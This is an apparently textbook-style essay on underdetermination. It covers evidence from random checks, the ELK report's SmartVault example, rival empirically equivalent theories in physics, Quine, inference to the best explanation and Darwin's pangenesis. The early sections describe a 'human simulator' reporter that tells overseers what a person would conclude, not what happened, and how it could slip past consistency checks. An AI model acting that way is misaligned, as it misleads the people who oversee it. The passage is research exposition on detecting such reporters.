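Twenty checks can still be good evidence for a particular labelling. Suppose someone labels all 100 statements before anyone picks 20 at random to check. If 30 of the labels are wrong, the probability that all 20 checks miss the errors is about 1 in 3,300. A labelling that passes is therefore probably right about most of the rest, unless there was strong reason to distrust it beforehand. This reasoning requires that the labels were not fitted to the checks and that every statement had a chance of being checked. The second condition fails if nobody can check the other 80 statements.

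### Two reporters with the same training score

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a case of this kind in the supervision of AI. They wrote their report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, for the Alignment Research Center, which works on making advanced AI safe.

Their example is the SmartVault, an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. A machine learning model, the *predictor*, receives the camera's view and a possible sequence of actions by the vault's machinery, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences may look good only because they swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. If the predictor forecasts the video correctly in such a case, its internal state presumably represents the tampering. The plan is to train an add-on, the *reporter*, to read that state and answer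 questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

People can supply training answers only for situations that they understand, for example those in which a much weaker AI controls the vault. At least two reporters fit all of these answers:

- The *direct translator* works out how the predictor represents things like the diamond, and reports what the predictor's state implies about them.
- The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the video, and reports what a person who saw them would conclude.

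The two answer every training question alike, so they have the same training error, and Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which one gradient descent would find. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up from 2022 (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge"), compares a safe diamond with a stolen one that a hacked camera still shows. Those two cases are the first and last rows here:

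| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief hacks the camera and takes it | Diamond | No | Yes |

Training answers can cover the first two rows, but someone who has only the video cannot answer the third correctly. If people label such a case anyway, they will label it wrongly, and the human simulator will then fit the data better than the direct translator.

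The same problem can arise when a language model replaces the vault's predictor. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) uses a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, as the reporter. The aim is to find patterns in the activations that indicate the truth even when the model's output is false.

Christiano and colleagues consider a reporter that resembles "grue", answering correctly unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana". They set it aside because they expect realistic regularization (training techniques that discourage needless complexity) to deal with it. The human simulator is harder to dismiss, because "what a person would conclude" is as natural and well entrenched a predicate as "what is in the room". Simplicity may even favour the human simulator, which only has to model how people reason. The direct translator has to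 connect human concepts to the predictor's internal workings, which may be far more complicated.

More and better checks do not remove the problem either. In one proposal, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool an observer, and then supplies the answers. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses and the operator exploits one that the observer doesn't think of. A reporter that imitates the observer will then make mistakes in training. But a reporter that looks for all 100 weaknesses, as a very thorough person might, will avoid those mistakes and still miss an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

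These arguments identify possible failures but don't estimate how often they would occur. The three researchers have one side propose a training method while the other looks for a conceivable case in which it fails. They reject the method if they find a single such case. The report contains no experiments.

### What consistency checks can do

Christiano and colleagues also discuss checking a reporter's answers against one another. Each answer can look reasonable by itself even when the pattern across situations shows that the reporter is a human simulator. If two break-ins are almost identical but the tampering is visible on camera in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that case is probably describing what people can see.

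Their more detailed example uses correlations. A thief tries to take the diamond, and the vault has a 1% chance of stopping him. It also has a separate 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems wrong. A harmless-looking action, X, raises the chance of tampering to 49%. The predictor has learned this, but people have not. After X, the video therefore looks fine about half the time, while people would expect it to look fine about 2% of the time.

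The human simulator interprets each reassuring video as a person would. To a person, a successful defence and tampering explain the video equally well, and there is little reason to suppose that both happened. So, after X, the simulator gives each a probability of about 25% and both together well under 1%, compared with about 6% if the two were independent. The direct translator gives 49% for tampering, 1% for a successful defence and about 0.5% for both, which is what independence implies. Even someone who doesn't know what X does could notice the suspicious negative correlation in the simulator's answers and penalize it.

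A bad reporter could also pass this test. It could start from the human simulator's answers, search for correlations that would reveal it, and adjust the answers to remove those correlations without changing what the answers imply about the video.

Christiano and colleagues suspect that some such way of cheating always exists. Otherwise, they argue, consistency checks alone would determine the truth. They think inductive biases, such as the expectation that simple models that have worked in the past will keep working, are extremely important for choosing between consistent stories.

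Even so, consistency checks may greatly increase the computation needed to give false answers. A reporter that can't predict which other situations its answers will be compared with has to keep them consistent across an enormous number of situations. Direct translation, which answers honestly, might then take the least computation. The worry is that the computation needed for cheating depends mostly on how complicated the human picture of the world is, so if the predictor is complicated enough, direct translation could take more. Christiano and colleagues call this objection "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some consistency check gives direct translation a large advantage.

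The contest behind the 2022 follow-up drew 197 proposals. Some rewarded reporters whose answers vary between situations with identical video, because the human simulator gives the same answers whenever the video is the same. The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the video. Its answers would vary as required, but the world they described would not necessarily be the actual one.

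Other proposals added consistency requirements, but these barely constrain the answers to some questions. What is happening on the dark side of the moon, for example, has hardly any bearing on the other answers. A question like that is easy to leave out. But where tampering is plausible, the video also doesn't settle whether anyone tampered with the camera, which is the question the reporter is there to answer.

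## Rival theories that make the same predictions

The hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" make different predictions about the first emerald examined after the chosen date, and a person can find out whether a reassuring reporter was right by walking into the vault. Some rival theories cannot be tested against each other in this way. Theories are *empirically equivalent* if they make the same predictions about everything anyone could observe, so that no measurement, however late or precise, would favor one over another.

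Rival theories that make the same predictions are the basis of a sceptical argument, which Tulodziecki sets out in detail in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* (2025). The argument's first premise is that every theory has an empirically equivalent rival that is incompatible with it. The second is that empirically equivalent theories are equally believable. If both are true, we are never justified in believing a theory's claims about things nobody can observe, such as quarks.

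### Examples from physics

Isaac Newton thought that space exists independently of the bodies in it, so that every body has an absolute velocity, its velocity relative to space itself. But his laws connect forces with accelerations, and gravity depends only on masses and distances. If every body in the universe had the same extra velocity v, a body's position x(t) would become x(t) + vt, while all distances and accelerations, and therefore all orbits, tides and collisions, would stay the same. "The universe as a whole is at rest" and "the universe as a whole is drifting at v" are therefore empirically equivalent when combined with Newton's laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Newton realised this and still believed that the universe was at rest. Bas van Fraassen made the example famous in 1980.

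Newtonian gravity provides a less trivial pair of rival theories. In the usual version, a body with no force on it moves in a straight line at constant speed, and gravity is a force that bends the planets' paths. In the 1920s, Élie Cartan and Kurt Friedrichs worked out a version with no gravitational force, in which matter curves spacetime and a falling body follows the straightest path available. The two versions predict the same orbits, but they describe the forces on an apple hanging from a branch differently. In the usual version, gravity pulls the apple down and the branch pulls it up with equal strength. In Cartan's version, the only force on the apple comes from the branch, which keeps it off the straightest path.

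The usual version also distinguishes situations that Cartan's does not. Suppose there were an extra gravitational field of the same strength and direction everywhere. All bodies would gain the same acceleration, so the field would not affect the distances between them. The usual version treats the universe with this field as different from the one without it, but Cartan's gives both the same curved spacetime. Requiring gravity to fade to nothing far from all matter would rule out the extra field, but this doesn't help if matter fills space evenly, as it does in simple models of the cosmos.

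General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, likewise attributes gravity to the curvature of spacetime. If we carry an arrow around a small loop in a curved space, keeping it as parallel to itself as possible, it comes back pointing in a different direction. In *teleparallel gravity*, this does not happen. Spacetime instead has *torsion*, which means that small parallelograms fail to close. Torsion acts somewhat like a force and accounts for the same motions. Physicists derive the equations of each theory from a single quantity, R for curvature and T for torsion, and with one choice of signs

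R = −T + B,

where B is a term whose total over any region depends only on conditions at the region's boundary. Such a term does not affect the equations inside the region. The two theories therefore agree on how clocks run, how light bends and what gravitational waves do, but disagree about whether spacetime is curved.

That may not make them fully equivalent. William Wolf and James Read argued in 2023 that a theory's empirical content may include more than its equations of motion. Boundary terms also matter, for instance in some calculations of black hole entropy. Wolf and Read thought a suitable treatment of the boundary might restore the equivalence.

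In quantum mechanics, the rivals differ more. In the standard account, a particle usually has no definite position until someone measures it. A mathematical object called the wave function, ψ, gives the probability of each result as |ψ|². David Bohm proposed in 1952 that particles always have positions and that the wave function guides them. For a single particle of mass m without spin, the velocity is

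v = (ħ/m) Im(∇ψ/ψ),

where ħ is a constant of nature and Im takes the imaginary part. If the probabilities of the possible positions match |ψ|² at one time, this rule keeps them matching at all later times. Bohm's theory thus gives the standard probabilities for where a particle will turn up. The agreement extends to other measurements, since an instrument reports its result through the position of something, such as a pointer or a spot on a screen. The two accounts disagree about whether the particle was anywhere before the measurement, and about whether chance is fundamental or only reflects our ignorance of the exact starting position. In a third account, the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result occurs, each in its own branch of reality.

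Bohm's theory makes almost the same predictions as the standard one. In the standard account, the wave function collapses on measurement, leaving only the part that corresponds to the result. In Bohm's theory it never collapses, so there is a tiny chance that the other parts will later have a visible effect. Bohm compared this chance to that of a kettle freezing on a fire. Norton observes that the same comparison could once have been used to dismiss any hope of distinguishing the older theory of heat from the theory that heat is the motion of molecules. Physicists did eventually distinguish them, by looking at cases unlike kettles.

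Boge (2025), in *Rethinking Holism and Underdetermination*, calls the rival accounts of quantum phenomena the only interesting real-world candidate for underdetermination that no evidence could remove. He considers even this example tentative, because observations might distinguish some of the accounts. Accounts in which wave functions collapse spontaneously make slightly different predictions, and experiments have ruled out some versions.

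### Made-to-order rivals

A few examples from physics do not show that *every* theory has an empirically equivalent rival. The philosopher André Kukla thought that only a general recipe for constructing rivals could show that, and he and others have proposed several:

- Everything observable is just as theory T implies, but T is false.
- T is true whenever someone is observing, and other laws hold the rest of the time.
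- Our universe is a perfect replica that depends on a machine, which its makers occasionally switch off for repairs.
- Newton's laws are correct, except that each force is really the sum of two forces that nobody can detect separately.

The last of these barely counts as a new theory. Carrier's *Underdetermination as an Epistemological Test Tube* takes it from Clark Glymour, who called the procedure "deoccamization" because it suspends Ockham's razor, the advice not to assume more than necessary.

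The first recipe, which is the simplest and most discussed, turns a theory T into the claim that everything observable is as T implies, but T is false. (If T concerns only observable things, this is a contradiction.) Applied to chemistry, the recipe gives "everything looks as if matter were made of atoms, but matter isn't made of atoms". This leaves open what matter is made of instead. It is true if any of the unspecified alternatives that would look the same is true, so its probability is the sum of theirs.

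Norton objects that such a rival is built by using T to work out what we should observe and then denying T, although those observations surely support T more than its denial. This is right if the denial of T includes all the ways T could be false, since most of them would have led us to expect different observations. But the manufactured rival includes only those that predict the same observations as T. Suppose T starts with a probability of 50%, the rival with 1%, and theories that predict something else share the remaining 49%. After observations rule out those other theories, T has a probability of about 98% and the rival about 2%. T is still fifty times as probable as the rival, just as it was at the start. The rival is negligible because its initial probability was low.

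The second recipe also applies to ordinary objects. If the laws could change whenever nobody is looking, we would have as much reason to doubt that a table is still there when we leave the room as to doubt that quarks exist. Tulodziecki therefore sees a trade-off. Recipes that guarantee a rival for every theory threaten all knowledge equally, so they pose no special problem for science. Examples from physics do pose a special problem, but they don't guarantee that other theories have rivals.

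Carrier nevertheless finds the recipes useful. Scientists reject these rivals almost unanimously, although no observation contradicts them. He infers that scientists must rely on standards other than agreement with observation, and that these standards are easiest to see when rival theories fit the observations equally well.

In the 1950s, the logician William Craig published a different way to preserve a theory's predictions. His method divides the theory's words into observational ones, like "red", and theoretical ones, like "electron". If a computer can check whether any given sentence is one of the theory's axioms, it can also list every theorem that follows from them. Whenever the nth theorem on the list contains only observational words, Craig's new theory adopts as an axiom that theorem repeated n times, with "and" between the copies. The repetition doesn't change the theorem's meaning,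 but it makes the new axioms mechanically checkable, because we can count the copies and see whether the repeated sentence is the theorem at that position on the list. The new theory entails every observational consequence of the old one without using any theoretical words.

Craig's construction is not a rival, however, because the original theory entails all of the new axioms and both can be true. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Kyle Stanford says that presenting it as an equivalent rival changes the subject. The worry was that there might be more than one well-supported account of what lies behind the phenomena. We already knew that we could believe only a theory's observable consequences, which is roughly what van Fraassen recommends.

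### Quine's thesis and his doubts

In *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, Quine (1975) claimed that our whole system of beliefs about the world has empirically equivalent alternatives that we could not reconcile with it by reinterpreting its words. He reasoned that scientific hypotheses imply observable events, but the events do not determine the hypotheses. He took it as obvious that different hypotheses about what lies behind the events could lead to the same observations. Stanford points out that Quine announces this without giving an independent argument for it.

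The condition about reinterpretation excludes trivial examples. If someone swapped the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook, the new text would contradict the old one on nearly every page. But a one-line glossary would remove all the contradictions, so the new text would not count as a new theory.

Quine's treatment of an example from Henri Poincaré shows how hard it can be to apply this condition. In one theory, space is infinite and solid objects keep their size as they move. In the other, space is a finite sphere and everything shrinks as it moves away from the centre. A traveller heading for the edge takes smaller and smaller steps and never arrives, and doesn't notice the shrinking because the traveller's ruler shrinks too. Norton reports that in 1975 Quine considered such alternatives one theory in different words. In his later book *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine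 says that the two differ in more than wording, because the finite theory needs the term "centre of space" and the infinite theory has no equivalent.

In the same book, Quine also doubts whether empirically equivalent theories need to conflict. If one theory affirms a sentence that the other denies, and no observation can decide between them, the sentence must contain some theoretical term that observation doesn't determine. Donald Davidson pointed out to Quine that we can treat this as two terms and spell it differently in each theory. For example, "spacetime₁ is curved" does not contradict "spacetime₂ is not curved". By repeating the procedure, we can make any two such theories compatible.

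Quine considered whether two theories that make the same predictions should both be called true. If the other theory is much clumsier than ours, he would dismiss the terms that ours lacks as meaningless. If it is just as elegant, he saw two options. The "sectarian" option is to count only the theory we currently use as true, while remaining free to switch. The "ecumenical" option is to count both as true. Quine says he vacillated between them, and he came to think the choice was a question of words.

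Underdetermination requires claims that cannot all be true, and Davidson's respelling removes the conflict between them. But physicists who disagree about whether spacetime is curved usually take themselves to be discussing the same spacetime, so giving each side its own word changes what at least one of them meant.

### One theory in two notations

In 1975, Quine also gave a test for whether two formulations express the same theory. They must be empirically equivalent, and some reinterpretation of the predicates of one must make it logically equivalent to the other.

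Without the first requirement, the test would count "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" as the same theory, because reading "green" as "grue" throughout turns the first into the second. That would be absurd, since the two lead us to expect different colours in 2031.

Versions of Newton's mechanics that give the universe different absolute velocities pass the test. If we read "absolute velocity" as "absolute velocity minus v" in the version where the universe is at rest, the claim that the universe has zero absolute velocity becomes the claim that its absolute velocity is v, and the laws stay the same.

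Glymour proposed a stricter test, *definitional equivalence*. Each theory's terms must be definable in the other, and translating a sentence into the other theory and back must return something equivalent to the original. Heisenberg's matrix mechanics and Schrödinger's wave mechanics, two early forms of quantum theory, are equivalent in this sense, at least once both are suitably complete. Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory and Einstein's special relativity are not equivalent in this sense, although they agree on all measurements with moving clocks and rods. In Lorentz's theory one state of motion is true rest, and nothing in Einstein's theory defines which one it is.

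The two versions of Newtonian gravity fail the test for equivalence for a similar reason, since Cartan's version does not determine whether there is an extra uniform field. In 2016, however, the philosopher of physics James Weatherall argued that they are equivalent on one natural understanding of the usual version, in which descriptions that differ only by such a field describe the same situation. So whether they pass depends on whether the undetectable difference is part of the theory, which the test can't establish.

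Norton argues that whenever philosophers can prove two theories empirically equivalent, there is reason to suspect that they are versions of one theory. The proof needs a manageable description of the theories' observable consequences, and usually the only one available is the theory itself, with its theoretical terms. So a proof short enough for a journal article has to match the structure of one theory to that of the other. If one theory has extra structure, such as Lorentz's state of rest, the other makes the same predictions without it, which suggests that the extra structure represents nothing real. Norton concludes that the known examples cannot support the generalization that every theory has a genuine rival.

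The argument is persuasive as a warning against generalizing from these examples. It doesn't show that there are no genuine rivals, because it doesn't cover pairs whose equivalence is too hard to prove. Even for known pairs, Norton accepts that a person can consistently insist on the difference, as Lorentz did for years after 1905. The step from "unnecessary for predictions" to "represents nothing" also relies on simplicity, and a defender of the sceptical argument will ask why simplicity should be a guide to the truth.

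Frost-Arnold and Magnus think it is sometimes right to identify apparent rivals, and give Einstein's arguments for relativity as an example, but they deny that there is a rule for deciding when. Bohm's theory is a difficult case. Norton notes that a traditionalist can call its hidden positions superfluous, because the wave function already contains everything needed to predict the measurement. A supporter of Bohm can reply that the positions explain why the measurement has a single result, which the standard account simply postulates.

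### What counts as observable, and what counts as support

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin criticised both premises of the sceptical argument in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991). Against the first, they argued that two theories are empirically equivalent only relative to the current state of science. New instruments change what people can observe. Most theories also yield predictions only in combination with auxiliary assumptions, which scientists add and discard over time, so two theories that now make the same predictions may make different ones when combined with later assumptions.

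The history of absolute velocity supports Laudan and Leplin's claim that empirical equivalence is open to revision. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light was a wave in an ether. If the ether was at absolute rest, then the speed of light measured on the moving earth should reveal the earth's absolute velocity, and the empirically equivalent versions of Newton's theory would have made different predictions. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the effect in 1887 and found none. The theories remained equivalent, and relativity later gave a reason to expect that no experiment would distinguish them.

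In 1994, Carl Hoefer and Alex Rosenberg replied that the argument does not apply to complete systems of the world. A complete system already includes all of its auxiliary assumptions, so there are no new ones to add. This reply protects Quine's thesis, but the thesis then applies only to theories that nobody has.

Laudan and Leplin argued against the second premise by distinguishing a theory's observable consequences from the evidence for it. Suppose someone claims that regular reading of scripture causes puberty in young males. This implies that boys who read scripture regularly will reach puberty. They do, but that is no evidence for the claim, since other boys do too. Conversely, a black crow is evidence that the next crow will be black, although neither fact follows from the other. Evidence can also support a hypothesis indirectly, by supporting a broader theory that entails the hypothesis.

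Indirect support can favour one of two hypotheses that have the same observable consequences. Suppose H and H′ are such a pair, and each has a probability of 50%. A broader theory, with a probability of 25%, entails H. It also entails that an unrelated experiment will have the result E, which would have a probability of 20% if the broader theory were false. If the experiment gives E, the probability of H rises to 75%, although neither H nor H′ entails E.

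Samir Okasha objected in 1997 that Laudan and Leplin's reasoning combines two incompatible principles. The first is that evidence for a hypothesis supports any theory that entails it, and the second is that evidence for a theory supports everything the theory entails. Carl Hempel had shown in 1945 that together these principles let evidence support unrelated claims. For example, evidence that a shopper spent $10 would support "the shopper spent $10 and the moon is made of cheese", and therefore that the moon is made of cheese. The calculation for H and H′ avoids this problem because it uses only the probabilities, not these principles.

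It works, however, because E had a probability of 60% if H was true and 20% if H′ was true before the experiment. Under a stronger definition, empirically equivalent theories must give every possible observation the same probability, and then by Bayes' rule no observation can change their relative probability. Laudan and Leplin's argument shows that theories with the same entailed consequences can be unequally supported by evidence. If theories also agree on all the probabilities, any difference in their plausibility must come from how plausible they were before the evidence.

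### Breaking ties with simplicity and other virtues

When scientists choose between such theories, they appeal to *theoretical virtues*, such as simplicity, unity, explanatory power and agreement with other accepted theories. Akaike's argument for preferring fewer adjustable parameters doesn't help them choose, because it is about predictive accuracy, and empirically equivalent theories predict equally well.

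Probability theory can settle some choices between theories that make the same predictions. "Newton's laws hold and the universe is at absolute rest" can't be more probable than "Newton's laws hold", so a person who asserts only what all versions of the theory share takes a smaller risk of being wrong. This supports leaving the question of absolute rest open, but physicists go further and say that there is no such thing. The argument is also less useful where the rivals share little apart from their predictions, as in quantum mechanics.

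Realists, who think we have good reason to believe that our best theories are at least approximately true, usually claim that theories with virtues such as simplicity and unifying power are more likely to be true. Van Fraassen replies that the virtues give us reasons to use a theory but not to believe it. Tulodziecki argues that even if the realists are right, ties will remain, because two theories may have different virtues, or the same ones to different degrees, and nobody has a principled way to weigh them. "Everything is caused by fairies" is simple and unifies a great deal. We can reject it on other grounds, but then we are not choosing by the virtues alone.

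One of her examples is the dispute over whether continents move. The theory that they move fitted the magnetism of ancient rocks and explained why similar fossils occur on different continents, but for a long time it lacked a plausible mechanism. The theory that they stay put agreed better with several other parts of geology and made progress on specialist puzzles. Both sides could claim agreement with other accepted theories, but they disagreed about how much each kind of agreement mattered. The two theories were not empirically equivalent, and evidence eventually decided between them. Tulodziecki concludes that virtues sometimes break ties, but that only studying the particular case can show whether they do.

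The choice between general relativity and teleparallel gravity involves similar trade-offs. General relativity describes spacetime with 10 numbers at each point. The usual form of teleparallel gravity uses 16, and the extra six have no effect on how anything moves, so general relativity is simpler. But defenders of teleparallel gravity can present it as a force theory with a mathematical structure like that of electromagnetism, which is a gain in unity.

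The two theories also suggest different successors. Physicists who want to explain the accelerating expansion of the universe have tried replacing R in one theory, or T in the other, with a more complicated function of the same quantity. The boundary term B then no longer drops out, so the modified theories make different predictions. If a torsion-based successor passed tests that the curvature-based ones failed, this would support torsion indirectly, in the way Laudan and Leplin describe. So far, no such successor has displaced general relativity.

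Virtues can also favour the wrong theory. In the late sixteenth century, three accounts of the planets' motions were about equally accurate. Ptolemy's put the earth at the centre, Copernicus's put the sun there, and Tycho Brahe's had the planets circling the sun while the sun circled a stationary earth. Carrier reports that astronomers around 1600 preferred Brahe's system, which kept most of the explanatory advantages of Copernicus's and still agreed with the accepted physics of Aristotle. That physics was mistaken, and the earth does move. Direct evidence of its motion came in 1729, when James Bradley announced that the apparent positions of stars shift slightly over the year because of the earth's changing velocity.

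## Alternatives nobody has thought of

Scientists can compare only theories that someone has proposed, as astronomers around 1600 could compare three accounts of the planets. Duhem raised this difficulty about light, which physicists had proposed was either a swarm of particles or a wave in a medium. Even if an experiment refuted one theory, he argued, the other might also be false, because light could be something nobody had imagined. John Stuart Mill had warned earlier, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that besides two hypotheses that fit the known facts there are "probably a thousand more" that our minds are unfitted to conceive.

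Unlike empirically equivalent theories, these rivals may make different predictions from the accepted theory, but nobody knows which experiment would bring out the difference.

### The best of a bad lot

Scientists often reason by *inference to the best explanation*. They list hypotheses that would explain the evidence, rank them by how well they explain it, and conclude that the top one is probably true. Van Fraassen, in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), objected to the last step:

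1. People can rank only the hypotheses that someone has proposed.
2. The ranking shows at most that one of these is better than the others.
3. To believe a hypothesis is to think it more likely true than false.
4. The best hypothesis on a list can be more likely true than false only if the truth is more likely than not to be on the list.
5. The ranking does not show whether the truth is on the list.

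Believing the best of the hypotheses considered requires already believing that the truth is probably among them. Otherwise, that hypothesis may be merely "the best of a bad lot".

In probabilities, let C be the claim that the truth is one of the hypotheses considered, and H the best of them. H can be true only if C is, so

P(H) = P(C) × P(H | C).

Suppose a list of hypotheses contains the truth with probability 0.6, and H, a hypothesis on the list, has a probability of 0.9 given that it does. The probability of H is then 0.54, but someone who forgets about the unlisted hypotheses will be 90% confident in it. H can be true only if the list contains the truth, so H can never be more probable than that, however strongly the evidence favours it over its listed rivals. Anyone who wants to be 95% sure of H must be at least 95% sure that the list contains the truth.

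Refuting the listed rivals doesn't remove this limit. In the example, H has a probability of 0.54, the other listed hypotheses share 0.06, and the unlisted ones share 0.40. Suppose an experiment refutes all the listed rivals and comes out exactly as H predicted. Let q be the probability of this result if one of the unlisted hypotheses is true. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of H is then 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.40q).

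| q | Probability of H after the experiment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 93% |
| 0.01 | 99% |

A success that would be very surprising if a hypothesis H were false can overcome the doubt raised by alternatives nobody has thought of. But nobody can calculate how probable that success would be if H were false, because the probability depends on those unstated alternatives.

Even when a list of theories probably includes the true one, the best theory on the list may not be worth believing. Van Fraassen imagines thinking that one of six horses will probably win a race and that horse No. 1 is the best of them. If he hears a great cheer at the end, No. 1's victory may be the best explanation, but he still need not believe that No. 1 won. If there is a 90% chance that one of the six wins, the favourite's chance could be barely over 15%.

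Van Fraassen considered two defences of the last step. The first is that people have a natural gift for thinking of the right hypotheses. He replied that natural selection favoured traits that worked in the past, whereas a new theory has to succeed in the future. The second is that scientists have to choose some theory to work with. But a choice can reveal very little about belief. A walker trapped in the mountains may try to jump a crevasse she expects to fall into if spending the night on the mountain would be just as deadly.

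Van Fraassen also offered a more aggressive argument. He claimed that many unformulated theories explain the evidence at least as well as our best one. They contradict one another, so most are false. If all we know about our theory's truth is that it belongs to this class, we should treat it as a random member, and it is probably false. The philosopher David Armstrong supposed that van Fraassen was "having a bit of fun". Van Fraassen admitted that he thought he knew what was wrong with the argument, but maintained that it worked against inference to the best explanation on its own terms. The argument gives every theory in the class equal weight, much as the no-free-lunch average does with completions of the data. People who have reasons to think some theories more likely than others can reject that weighting.

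Shaffer (2021), in *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection, IBE and Rationality*, takes the bad-lot objection to require that the truth is always more likely to be outside the list of theories considered than on it, which would be hard to establish. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), a reply to Stathis Psillos that van Fraassen co-wrote, sets a weaker requirement. It argues that defenders of inference to the best explanation have to give a reason for thinking that the truth is on the list, and that van Fraassen need not show that it is outside.

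### Can scientists rank theories without knowing some truths?

Peter Lipton argued in 1993 that if scientists rank hypotheses reliably, as the objection assumes, then the hypotheses they consider must often include the true one. To rank hypotheses reliably, scientists need background beliefs that are at least roughly true. A doctor who ranks explanations of a fever relies on beliefs about infection, and would rank the explanations badly if those beliefs were badly wrong. But scientists reached many of their background beliefs through earlier inferences to the best explanation. If their rankings are reliable, those earlier inferences must often have found the truth, so the hypotheses considered at the time must often have included it.

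Lipton's reply works against a critic who grants that scientists are good at ranking theories by their closeness to the truth. A critic can grant less, for example only that scientists are good at telling which theory fits the observations better. Ranking systems of planetary motion by the accuracy of their predictions requires true beliefs about angles in the sky, but hardly any about what moves the planets. A good record in one field also doesn't show that the list of theories is complete in a new one. Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, also finds Lipton's reply unconvincing, although he rejects van Fraassen's argument on other grounds.

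Lipton also pointed out that a scientist can compare a theory with its denial. One of the two must be true, so no possibility is left out. But the denial covers many theories, most of them unstated. It explains nothing in particular, and the probability of the evidence given the denial is again the unknown q.

Schupbach (2014), in *Is the Bad Lot Objection Just Misguided?*, argues that a poor list of hypotheses is no fault of the rule for choosing among them, just as we blame the premises when a valid deduction from false premises has a false conclusion. The comparison is imperfect, because the 0.54 example has no false premise. The evidence is accurate and H is the best hypothesis listed. The reasoning lacks the premise that the list probably contains the truth, and adding that premise changes the rule.

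In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Dellsén (2017) distinguishes two kinds of reply to the objection. "Reactionary" replies, like Schupbach's, call it fallacious, incoherent or misguided, while "revisionary" replies accept that inference to the best explanation needs reformulating. He concludes that the most influential reactionary replies do nothing to undermine the objection.

Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, gives a revisionary reply. He allows the inference only to someone who already has certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, so it comes fairly late in an inquiry. This fits how careful scientists behave. Explaining where confidence in the list comes from then requires explaining how scientists justify those beliefs, and the history of science is relevant to that.

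### Darwin's theory of heredity

Kyle Stanford thinks that scientists have usually overlooked serious alternatives to their theories. In *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001), he argued that underdetermination can arise without empirically equivalent theories, as long as, whenever scientists consider believing a theory, there is probably another that the existing evidence supports equally well. This underdetermination is transient, but Stanford calls it *recurrent* because, by the time later evidence decides between the two theories, the accepted one will have unconceived rivals of its own.

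Stanford argues from the history of science. When Aristotle's mechanics was dominant, the available observations also supported the later theories of Descartes and Newton, which nobody had yet thought of. The evidence for each of those theories, when it was dominant, likewise supported later ones. Today's theories are more successful, but Stanford sees no reason to think that today's theorists are better at imagining alternatives. He therefore infers that our best theories probably also have rivals that nobody has thought of.

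Stanford (2006), in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, excludes silly alternatives by counting only those that the evidence of the time supported well and that scientists later took seriously enough to adopt. His main case in that paper is the theory of heredity that Charles Darwin published in 1868.

In his theory of heredity, *pangenesis*, Darwin proposed that every cell throws off tiny particles, or "gemmules", which circulate through the body, multiply by division and collect in the reproductive organs. In the offspring, they direct the growth of parts like those they came from. On this theory, the parent's body causes the child's features by way of the gemmules. Modern genetics instead attributes the resemblance between parent and child to a common cause, the genetic material that both carry. According to Stanford, Darwin did not conceive of this kind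 of explanation.

Francis Galton thought of an alternative to pangenesis, his cousin Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. He first tested pangenesis by transfusing blood between rabbits of different breeds. If gemmules, the hereditary particles Darwin proposed, travelled in the blood, some of the young should have shown traits of the other breed, but Galton found no such change in 88 young from 13 litters. He described his alternative in a letter to Darwin of 3 November 1875, and soon gave a fuller account in *A Theory of Heredity*. He called all the hereditary germs in a newly fertilised egg the "stirp". Only a few of them develop into the body, and the rest pass to the next generation. Galton compared the stirp to a nation and the body to its elected representatives. Parent and child are then like assemblies elected by two related nations, so the parent's body does not produce the child's.

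| Observation | Darwin's explanation | Galton's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A child resembles a parent | The parent's body parts shed gemmules that build similar parts in the child | Both develop from the same line of germs |
| A disease skips a generation | Gemmules can stay dormant | Most of the disease's germs develop in one generation, and the few left over need another to multiply |
| An animal regrows a lost part | Gemmules gather at the wound | Nearly every part of the body contains germs of all kinds |
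| A change acquired in life seems to pass to offspring | The changed part sends gemmules to the reproductive organs | The evidence is usually poor, or the same conditions affected both the body and the germs; occasionally the body's germs do reach the reproductive organs |

Darwin wrote to Galton on 7 November 1875 that he found Galton's essay "excessively difficult to understand" and could only guess at some of the points on which they differed. Stanford sees this as strong support for his argument. Darwin had missed a whole class of explanations, and had trouble recognising it even when Galton presented one.

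The letter also supports a different reading. Darwin objected that the use and disuse of organs had inherited effects, and said he attributed more to this every year. He had also collected new cases, probably of injuries that seemed to pass to offspring, which left him without "a shadow of doubt". Pangenesis explained such reports directly, while Galton had to explain most of them away. The evidence as Darwin understood it therefore favored pangenesis, and his trust in poor data was at least as much to blame as a lack of imagination. He was not baffled for long either. In December he told Galton that his son George had been explaining their differences.

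One response to Stanford is to believe only the parts of a theory that are likely to survive its replacement. Anjan Chakravartty argues that a defence of this kind would answer both Stanford's argument and an older one, which infers that present theories will fail because successful past theories did. He therefore regards Stanford's argument as a red herring. Magnus (2009) replies in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation* that unconceived alternatives also help to explain why science falls short when it does.

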